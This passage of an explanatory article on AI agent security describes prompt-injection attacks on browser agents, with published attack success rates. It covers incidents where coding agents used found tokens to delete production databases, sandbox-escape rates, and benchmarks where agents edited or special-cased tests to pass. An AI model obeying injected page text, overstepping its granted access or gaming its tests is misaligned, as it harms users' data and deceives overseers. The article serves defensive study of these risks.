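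Stripe's records are a better source for the shop agent's most important question, which is how many times an order was charged. A stranger can put almost anything in a delivery note, but the note can't change those records. The agent needs a credential to check them, and an attacker may try to steal or misuse that credential.

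## How dangerous is it to let an agent read the web?

A stranger can write an entire web page, whereas text planted in a shop's logs has to fit into a field such as a delivery note. The agent reading the page may be using a browser already signed in to its user's email, cloud services and payment accounts, so a page that misleads the agent can put all of those at risk.

### Text, logins and actions in one place

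A browser agent reads text that strangers wrote, works in accounts its user has signed in to, and can click, type and submit forms. Removing any one of these three makes the agent safer. An agent with no accounts gives an attacker little to steal, and one that reads only trusted text is hard for an outsider to attack. An agent that can't submit forms can do less harm, but it can still leak data, because opening a web address can send data to the address's owner. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic calls prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and act for the user.

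Once a user signs in, the website accepts later requests from that browser as the user's own, so an attacker doesn't need a password. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, points out that the signed-in session serves as the credential, and that a company sees no suspicious login when an agent misuses it. If the web shop's owner gives an agent a browser signed in to Stripe, the agent has level 5 access.

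A browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading another site's pages. It doesn't stop a person or an agent from reading an email and then opening the bank's site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) offers a benchmark of attacks that make an agent carry data between sites, and notes that earlier research on attacks mostly targeted single pages. Researchers at the University of Washington used ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to get one website to steal information from another embedded in it. They found the conditions for similar attacks in three other products, and the browsers that gave agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

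*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) calls such an agent a confused deputy, a program that gets its authority from one party but lets another decide how to use it. In one experiment, the user asked an agent to summarise a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the work. The agent opened the review and approved an outside program's access to the user's account. In the other experiment, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the agent registered an outsider's address to receive the account's billing events.

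Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When a harmless note replaced the attack, the agents took the unauthorised action in none of 92 runs. Hossen then told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise a grant, but 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks had succeeded on pages whose wording and addresses made the parties' roles obvious, so testing only those pages would have made the instruction look much more effective.

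A check by the website worked better. Before each run, Hossen gave the site a list of what the user's task had authorised, and the site compared each request with the list. The agents were as easy to mislead as before, but the site rejected the request in all 70 attacks. It also allowed all 73 legitimate requests.

The 73 runs repeated a few attacks on pages that Hossen had built, so 100% isn't the rate to expect from attacks in general. The test site also didn't require a second confirmation, and the agents ran in an open-source framework without the safeguards that companies add to their own products.

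### A test page and the open web

An agent that checks a repair in the shop's test copy also uses a browser, but it needs to open only one site. The shop's developers wrote most of the text there and the customers are invented, so an attacker would have to get text into the copy and would gain little from it. Codex used its browser this way in the OpenAI project. Much of the evidence that browsers help agents check their work therefore comes from access far safer than a signed-in browser that can open any page.

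The separation can fail. If the owner fills the test copy with real orders, the copy will also contain customers' delivery notes. The agent may leave the copy to look up an error message on a forum. A developer may also run the test in their everyday browser, with email open in another tab.

Using one browser for both jobs also exposes the developer's tools to the web. Many developers run database tools and test copies of their software on their own computers, at addresses that only that computer can reach. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes attacks in which hostile web content made agents misuse such tools. Perplexity's Comet browser gave the attacker control of the computer, and Microsoft's Edge corrupted a database. Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome had restrictions meant to keep agents away from these local addresses, but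 Zenity quickly got around them.

An agent can read the open web without being logged in to the user's accounts. Fortune (2025) describes a "logged out mode" in Atlas that works this way, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user in control on sensitive sites. Logged-out browsing is enough for reading documentation, but a page could still give the agent false information or get it to send out source code it has already read.

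### Anthropic's test results

Anthropic has published more attack rates for browser agents than its main competitors. VentureBeat compared the companies' disclosures in spring 2026 and found no comparable browser figure from OpenAI, Google or Meta. These are Anthropic's results, in percent:

| Published | Model or product | What the test counted | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
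|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 test cases, with the agent acting without approval | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Attacks the model encountered, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Attacks the model viewed, with 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Attempts, 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5 | 0.5 |
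| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Attempts, 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.7 | 0 |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Attacks that reached the model, from a set by professional attackers | 3.8 | 0 |

Anthropic changed the test between February and May, so the roughly 60-fold difference between these numbers doesn't show that Claude became easier to attack. The February attacks came from an automated system that combined known techniques, while the May attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

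The measured success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 varied widely by test. Without added safeguards, it was 8.0% in Anthropic's November test and 5.1% in its February test. It was 17.6% on the newer attacks reported in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, though only that run let the model reason at length first.

The safeguards of November 2025 became outdated even faster. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in the original test, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% against the newer attacks.

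Comparisons within one test are more useful. At least one of ten attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios, compared with 11 for Opus 5. More capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Reasoning at length raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%.

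The zero for Opus 5 depends on a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls auto mode. A probe scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a classifier checks each action the agent is about to take against the user's request and blocks dangerous ones. With auto mode on, no attempt against Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, and one attempt against Opus 4.8 did.

Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, 0 out of 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Attackers also choose their methods, so the next attack may be unlike any in the sample. With the safeguards on, 0.3% of the same kind of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and all the successful ones were in scenarios that Anthropic describes as low-severity.

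Developers who build their own agents may not get these safeguards. VentureBeat noted in May that Opus 4.8 came without them through Anthropic's programming interface, so the column without safeguards is more relevant to developers who use it that way.

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 web pages a month and one page in 10,000 contains an attack, so they encounter ten attacks a month. At a 31.5% success rate, about three attacks would succeed each month, and at 3.7%, about one would succeed every three months. The number of pages and the share containing attacks are invented, and someone targeting the company could make attacks much more frequent.

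Anthropic has used part of the improvement to give the agent more freedom. In August 2025 it advised against letting the extension act without a person's approval, and the extension asked before purchases and other risky actions. When Anthropic made the extension generally available a year later, the classifier approved actions automatically unless the user turned this off. Making each attack less likely to succeed may not reduce harm if people also let the agent do more with less supervision.

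### The setting and the number of attempts

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports very different attack success rates in two settings. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in any scenario, even after 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and within 200 attempts the attacker achieved 78.6% of their goals at least once. Safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

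The published figures don't show how much of the difference between the coding and graphical results comes from the setting, because the graphical test also used a stronger attacker. Anthropic had obtained that attacker because Opus 4.5 had reached 0% against the previous one. Opus 4.6 also scored 0% against the previous attacker in the graphical setting when it reasoned at length.

Opus 4.6's score of zero in coding hasn't held for later models either. In July, Anthropic reported that 7.03% of attacks in its coding test succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The attacker may have improved, or the models may be less resistant than Opus 4.6. Either way, a developer can't assume a coding agent is immune because no attack succeeded against an earlier one.

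The effect of persistence depends on whether every scenario is a little vulnerable or a few are very vulnerable. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p* = 0.178, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so Opus 4.6 must have resisted every attempt in some scenarios and been easier than average to attack in others.

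Opus 5 shows the same thing more clearly. Attempts succeeded at nearly equal rates in the graphical test (0.54%) and the coding test (0.56%), but the graphical successes all came from 1 of 14 scenarios, while the coding successes came from 13 of 40. A developer could study and fix a single weak scenario, but would find it harder to deal with weaknesses in a third of them.

Repeated attempts also make attacks on other companies' models more likely to succeed. In a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers, an attacker's chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% within 15 attempts. For Opus 5, it rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. Anthropic published the comparison and tested its own models without added safeguards. The other companies' public services may have included some.

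Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the agent is set up and risks detection with each attempt. This is reasonable for an attack on one company, but thousands of agents can read a public web page, and the attacker needs only one of them to fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler has already found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

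### PleaseFix and BioShocking

Unlike Anthropic's tests, Zenity's research was meant to show how much damage a successful attack could do in real products. Zenity presented the results, which it named PleaseFix, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, the attacks worked against Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge without the victim having to click on anything.

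A user who asked Claude in Chrome to summarize recent emails could lose the contents of their inbox, give a stranger access to every file in their Google Drive, and lose control of their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Zenity reports that the attack worked even in the mode that asks for permission before acting. Atlas sent phishing messages to a victim's WhatsApp contacts and, in another demonstration, helped place an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker. Gemini deleted live servers from a victim's Amazon cloud account. The server deletion is the most relevant to developers because the agent reached production through an ordinary browser login.

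The companies responded differently:

- Perplexity rated a report about access to the user's files as critical and added a hard block to Comet. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, confirmed in February 2026 that the block stopped the original attack. Zenity later got past the block twice by other routes.
- Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "Informative" in January 2026 and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*.
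- OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the problems in both Atlas and Claude in Chrome remained unpatched.

LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated an attack it called BioShocking, in which a web page convinces an agent that it's playing a game and must hand over the user's credentials to win. According to LayerX, as quoted by SecurityWeek, the agent applies "game logic – not real-world safety logic" to its actions. An agent that would normally refuse to give away passwords could therefore fail to recognize that it was doing so.

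eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists the responses of six vendors. LayerX marked the problem as fixed in Atlas and recorded a failed patch for Claude's Chrome extension. Perplexity closed or ignored the report on Comet, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond.

Unlike ordinary software bugs in these products, neither disclosure can be traced to a particular faulty version that users can replace. Borah describes one such bug that let any website insert prompts into Claude's extension, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.41. Another let a different browser extension give Claude commands. Anthropic partly fixed it in version 1.0.70, but researchers got around the fix within a day. Extensions remain a separate route for attacks. In September 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how such extensions could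 manipulate the agents in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome. A defence that only scans web pages might not detect commands that come from an extension.

### Is browser injection solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The company still hoped to make agents trustworthy by searching for attacks automatically, training models against them and responding quickly to new ones. After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder was more optimistic in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though according to the article, the zero result requires auto mode. Anthropic is more cautious and calls the problem "a moving target".

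Some critics think a low rate is the wrong goal. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and said he found it hard to imagine how releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea. The number is now out of date, although Borah still used it to describe the extension's defences in September 2026. The argument also holds at lower rates, because an ordinary access rule blocks a forbidden action every time, whereas training a model only makes the action unlikely. Bargury (2026), writing for Zenity in *PleaseFix*, similarly argues that browser makers have removed old barriers between websites and rely mainly on the model's training to replace them.

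Zenity's findings and Anthropic's figures can both be true. Zenity sent its reports on Claude in December 2025 and January 2026, months before Opus 5 came out, and its demonstrations show that an attack can work without showing how often it does. Anthropic's test of 129 scenarios can't rule out attacks it didn't include. When Zenity Labs published the Claude attacks, it wrote that the risks persisted. A direct test would run those attacks many times against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells a browser agent and Zenity sells protection from such agents.

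Earlier tests give reason to doubt that the current 0% attack success rate will last. In the graphical setting, one attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 0% of the time, but a stronger one succeeded at the first attempt 28.0% of the time. Still, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the same scenarios, and auto mode now checks both what the agent reads and what it does. An attacker has to get past both checks, which is harder than fooling the model alone.

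That second check depends on how clearly the user's request separates good actions from bad ones. If the user asks only for a summary, approving a stranger's access plainly doesn't match. In Hossen's other experiment, the user had asked the agent to finish any pending setup. Registering an address for billing events was a normal part of that job, and only the address itself was wrong. Hossen didn't test auto mode, but a classifier that compares the action with such a request might approve the registration, because the user never said where the billing events should go.

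## What happens when an agent finds or holds credentials?

A browser agent can act in its user's accounts because the user has signed in. An agent that works with files and commands can gain the same access by reading a file that contains a key, even if nobody has signed in.

On a developer's own computer, "the agent runs as you", with your file permissions and credentials, according to Docker, which sells sandboxes meant to change this. An agent searching for the cause of a bug may open a settings file that contains a password, and can then copy the password into a command. The server that receives the command checks that the password is valid and allows the action. It usually can't detect that an agent sent the command, or that the password's owner created it for a different job.

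An agent can therefore do whatever its own tools allow, plus whatever any key it can read and send allows. If somebody left the live Stripe key in the web shop's project folder, an agent that has the source code and can run commands that reach the internet has level 5 access, though the owner may believe it has level 1.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, its hosting provider Railway and the agent each gave an account of what happened.

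The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete data. One request deleted the production data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

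The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Crane's post and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* both place the deletion on 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists it under 27 April, but that is probably the date of the listing, because Crane had published the post two days earlier.

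In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab also admits that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas deletions made through the company's website could be undone within 48 hours.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had one covering its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

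The loss was also temporary. Crane wrote the post before Railway found a way to restore the data. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

Both writers had something to defend. Crane's company had left a powerful token in a file, and Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that much of the internet blamed Crane for the loss. Railway's interface had carried out the deletion, and Railway also used its response to promote its own tools for agents. The facts that both sides accept, including the token and the single request, are therefore the most reliable.

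The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every principle it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of such self-reported details. A model can accurately describe the commands in its transcript, but the transcript doesn't necessarily record why it chose them. When asked for a reason, it writes a plausible one, and a confession is a plausible reply to an angry question. The agent might have written the same words even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. It also cited a rule against destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, although deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command.

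### What would have prevented the deletion?

If the agent's explanation is right, the one fact it lacked was that the volume held production data. Its token covered the whole account, so it could presumably have looked up which services used the volume before deleting it. It didn't look, much as Codex declared robot tasks complete without taking another photograph. Another observation tool would have helped only if the agent had used it.

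The agent would have seen a refusal that named the services depending on the volume, whether or not it thought to check. That might well have been enough to stop it, though in Shah's tests the same model, Opus 4.6, recognised most planted attacks and still ran some dangerous commands.

A token without permission to delete the production volume would have stopped the agent whatever it believed, because Railway would have rejected the request. PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains. If those were the domains of the live service, a token limited to the production environment could have managed them but could also have deleted the volume, and a token limited to staging could have done neither. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Crane says Railway didn't offer one, and the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in how much of the account they cover, not in which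 actions they allow. So Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed is doubtful.

Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, which Tom's Hardware read as an admission of some fault. The delay helps even when the agent is mistaken and the token grants too much access. It can't help if an agent sends a customer list to a stranger.

### A comparison that erased a database

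In July 2026 an agent destroyed a live database while trying to find out how the database differed from the code. The agent's user had already given it a key, so it hadn't searched for one.

The user was a developer working on a personal website. They had decided to try Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and lost the whole database "within 10 mins", according to their Reddit post, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent was running Claude Opus 5 and had access to the live database, hosted by Supabase. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, adds that the agent could run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

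The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why this was dangerous. To work out what a database should look like, older versions of Prisma replay its full history of changes in a disposable copy called a shadow database, which they empty at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates this copy itself, but some hosting companies don't permit that, so the user has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the live database.

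Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated history. Two tables disappeared altogether because that history didn't include them. Antipov lists almost 130 entries about software tools among the losses, along with users, reviews and ratings. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

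The agent's check and report were accurate but came too late. Abdelwahab had written in April that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse, but this one stopped. It needed to look at the target before running the command. A table of real users would have strongly suggested that the database wasn't disposable. A read-only login would have made the mistake harmless, because the database would have rejected the command to drop its tables.

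Madden, who works for Prisma, argues that such disasters are failures of tools rather than agents. The article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no command to wipe everything. That version would have prevented the July mistake, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the storage through the hosting company. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the production keys from connecting directly and running any command.

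Madden also describes how feedback can lead an agent to cause damage. When a database tool blocks a destructive command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to make the command succeed may add that option. In one case, Madden writes, an agent given a request about a single field dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to production and the tool didn't check for this.

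### Keys left behind by looking

An agent can also expose a credential while doing what its user asked. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to look at the staging database. The agent proposes a command that contains the password, since the query won't work without it. The developer approves the command and clicks "don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the exact command, including the password, in a settings file in the project folder. If the developer publishes the folder, they also publish the password.

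The security company Apiiro searched for such files on GitHub, where programmers share code, and published its findings in November 2026. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), which gives the fullest breakdown, 1,122 of 104,185 public copies of the settings file contained a total of 1,379 secrets. Secrets in earlier versions of the files, shared settings and saved conversations with agents brought the total to 2,539. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files, but this appears to be the number of files that contained secrets. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) counts 1,994 affected repositories and mentions database passwords among the secrets.

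About 1% of the settings files held a secret, but the risk grew with use. According to Cornelißen, Apiiro found secrets in a tenth of the files larger than 8 kilobytes and in fewer than one in 500 of the smallest. A long file generally means the developer has saved many approvals. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, including Opus 5.5. A better model doesn't solve the problem because the harness controls what is saved.

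Apiiro sells security products and has a reason to make the problem sound serious. It also didn't test the credentials, so some may have expired or never have given access to anything important. In April, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) described an earlier scan of roughly 46,500 published software packages. The settings file appeared in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. This rate may be higher than Apiiro's because the scan covered a different kind of material, and 33 is a small number. IT Post reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code said in response to Apiiro's findings that the company was considering a way to remove secrets from saved commands.

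A saved approval also lets the command run again without a person seeing it. The file that holds the password is an ordinary project file, so the next agent to search the folder may find it. PocketOS's agent found its token in much the same way.

### Credentials and networks outside the sandbox

A sandbox should keep such keys out of reach, but it can have gaps. Anthropic tested how its models behave when it does, by giving them tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside it:

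| Model | Share of scenarios (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape sandboxes. The result matters beyond the few organisations that can use Mythos, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the publicly available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

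These rates measure how often a model uses an opening when it has one, so they would overstate how often it escapes a sound sandbox. They may also understate how often it would use an opening in real work. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Taken at face value, 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. That is low enough to make the gap less valuable to an attacker, but much too high to justify leaving a production key where the model could reach it through the gap.

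The people running a test can also be wrong about where its boundaries are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. As in the July deletion, an agent acted on a live system in what was supposed to be a disposable setting, but here the false information came from the agent's operators. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary users' models have, as is usual for such tests.

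*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a containment failure in which a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. An agent can do little with a credential if it can't reach a system that accepts it, so restricting network access limits the damage from keys that nobody knew were there. But an agent without internet access also can't look up a payment at Stripe.

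### Longer runs and less review

People have less reason to watch an agent that can check its own work, and OpenAI's Codex team made human review optional. If people review less, more mistakes can get through even when the agent makes fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the shop's software and 20 are faulty. A person reviews every change and catches 80% of the faults, so 4 get through. The owner then gives the agent a browser and logs, which cut the number of faulty changes to 8. Reassured, the owner has only one change in five reviewed. With the same 80% catch rate, nearly 7 faults now get through.

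If *e* is the number of faulty changes, *r* the share that a person reviews and *d* the share of faults the reviewer catches, the number that get through is

*e*(1 − *rd*)

The owner in this example would have to keep reviewing about 63% of the changes to let through no more than 4 faults. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays as good at finding faults. That may be optimistic, since the remaining faults didn't show up in the browser or the logs, and a person looking at the same pages may miss them too.

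The owner may still have chosen well. Reviewing 20 changes takes a fifth of the time, and that saving may be worth seven misplaced buttons. It would be harder to justify if each of the seven changes had some chance of deleting the order history, so the right amount of review depends on what the agent's credentials let it do.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward gives no protection against fast, permanent ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds. Somebody watching closely might have stopped it partway, but at PocketOS they would have had only nine seconds. OpenAI says that its central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is quick for a run lasting days but would have been too slow for the single request at PocketOS. A person can prevent an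 action that fast only if the agent needs their approval first.

Less review can also delay discovery. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment took place in January 2026, and the company didn't identify it until August at the earliest. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases as serious. No human team could read that many transcripts, so the people responsible for the agents had to rely on another model to find out what the agents had done.

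It is hard to say how much self-checking itself contributes to this. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work. The agent was clearly unsupervised in that story, but the story doesn't show that better observation tools were the reason. People also leave agents unsupervised because they are busy or because nothing has gone wrong yet. The developer in the July case wrote that weaker models had never wiped the database.

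## Can an agent pass its checks without doing the work?

An owner who reviews only some of an agent's changes has to rely on the agent's checks for the rest. Suppose the shop's developers have written a test that presses "Pay" twice and requires exactly one charge. The agent can pass it by repairing the checkout. It can also change the required number from one to two, or write code that detects the test's shopping cart and drops the second charge only for that cart. The test passes in all three cases, but only the repair stops customers from being charged twice.

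An agent can look at what the system did, such as the charges that followed a double press, or it can read the test code that decides whether it has passed. Reading the test can help an honest agent, because a test often states the requirement more precisely than the request does. But it also shows the agent the least it needs to do to pass. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking is different from honestly missing an error, and running more tests won't prevent it if the agent can rewrite them.

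### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tests that no correct program could pass. It used 103 contest-style problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, each a repair of a real software bug that developers have since fixed. A model altered the tests in one of two ways. The one-off version changed a single expected answer, so a test requiring f(2) = 4 now required f(2) = 5. The conflicting version kept the original line and added the contradictory one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5.

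For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran each altered test on both the developers' fix and the unchanged code, and discarded it if either passed. They told the agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed must therefore have broken the specification or the instructions, so the share of tasks it passed is its cheating rate.

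GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 54% of the one-off tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 39%. The agents cheated much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 3 of the 103 one-off versions. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since within SWE-bench the agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier.

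The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 created a type of value that equals any text. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that the second of two identical calls returned a different answer. These tricks leave the tests untouched but add code to the program that could give wrong results to anything else that relies on it.

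Some of the passes were less serious. Sonnet 3.7 corrected one test by restoring a line that had been altered. This violated an instruction, but a developer who heard about the change might have welcomed it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that inconsistent tests can lead agents to make repairs they openly disclose. The harness also required agents to complete a fixed number of turns, so an agent that stopped and explained the problem, as instructed, was told that it had failed and had to continue. The rates therefore measure how often agents break a rule when they are stuck and under pressure to pass, not how often they cheat in ordinary work.

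### Hidden, read-only and editable tests

The agents in the results above could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench tasks with the tests hidden, and again with tests the agents could read but not edit.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The low cheating rate doesn't show that the agents had become more honest, because an agent that can't see a wrong expected answer is unlikely to produce it. Most of the few that still passed had written code that tolerated a wide range of unexpected tests.

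Making the tests read-only restored agents' honest performance and prevented them from passing by editing the tests. This worked especially well on Opus 4.1, which relied on editing. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test or redefined what "equal" meant.

The researchers also tried several changes while leaving the tests editable. These are the cheating rates on the conflicting versions, in percent:

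| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49 | 12 |
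| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average | 38 | 33 |

The option to stop removed most of the OpenAI models' cheating and only slightly reduced their honest performance, which suggests that many agents cheated because the harness gave them no other way to finish. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

The last row shows that agents solved 83% of the original tasks instead of 80% when they could submit again after seeing which tests had failed. They also cheated more often on the impossible ones.

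### Results on 2026 models

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28% to 30% of them, and Fable 5 on 18%. These rates are lower than the 50% for Opus 4.1 a year earlier, but the comparison is rough. Liang and colleagues stopped each run after 300 messages and counted unfinished runs as honest, so the rate among finished runs was higher.

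The improvement was also easy to undo. In a second condition, each model first completed ten maintenance jobs in which the right repair was to update an outdated test. The models kept notes for later sessions and often recorded a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". With these notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The other Sonnet and Opus models' rates rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, while Fable 5's hardly changed.

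Liang and colleagues also built 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program, which the agent couldn't edit, had a broken safeguard. In one, a function that should have kept records for 3,650 days returned zero. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. In 3% of attempts without notes and 82% with them, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. Across the five models, 79% of the altered tests required the faulty result, so they would fail if a developer later repaired the safeguard.

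### Answers in a repository's history

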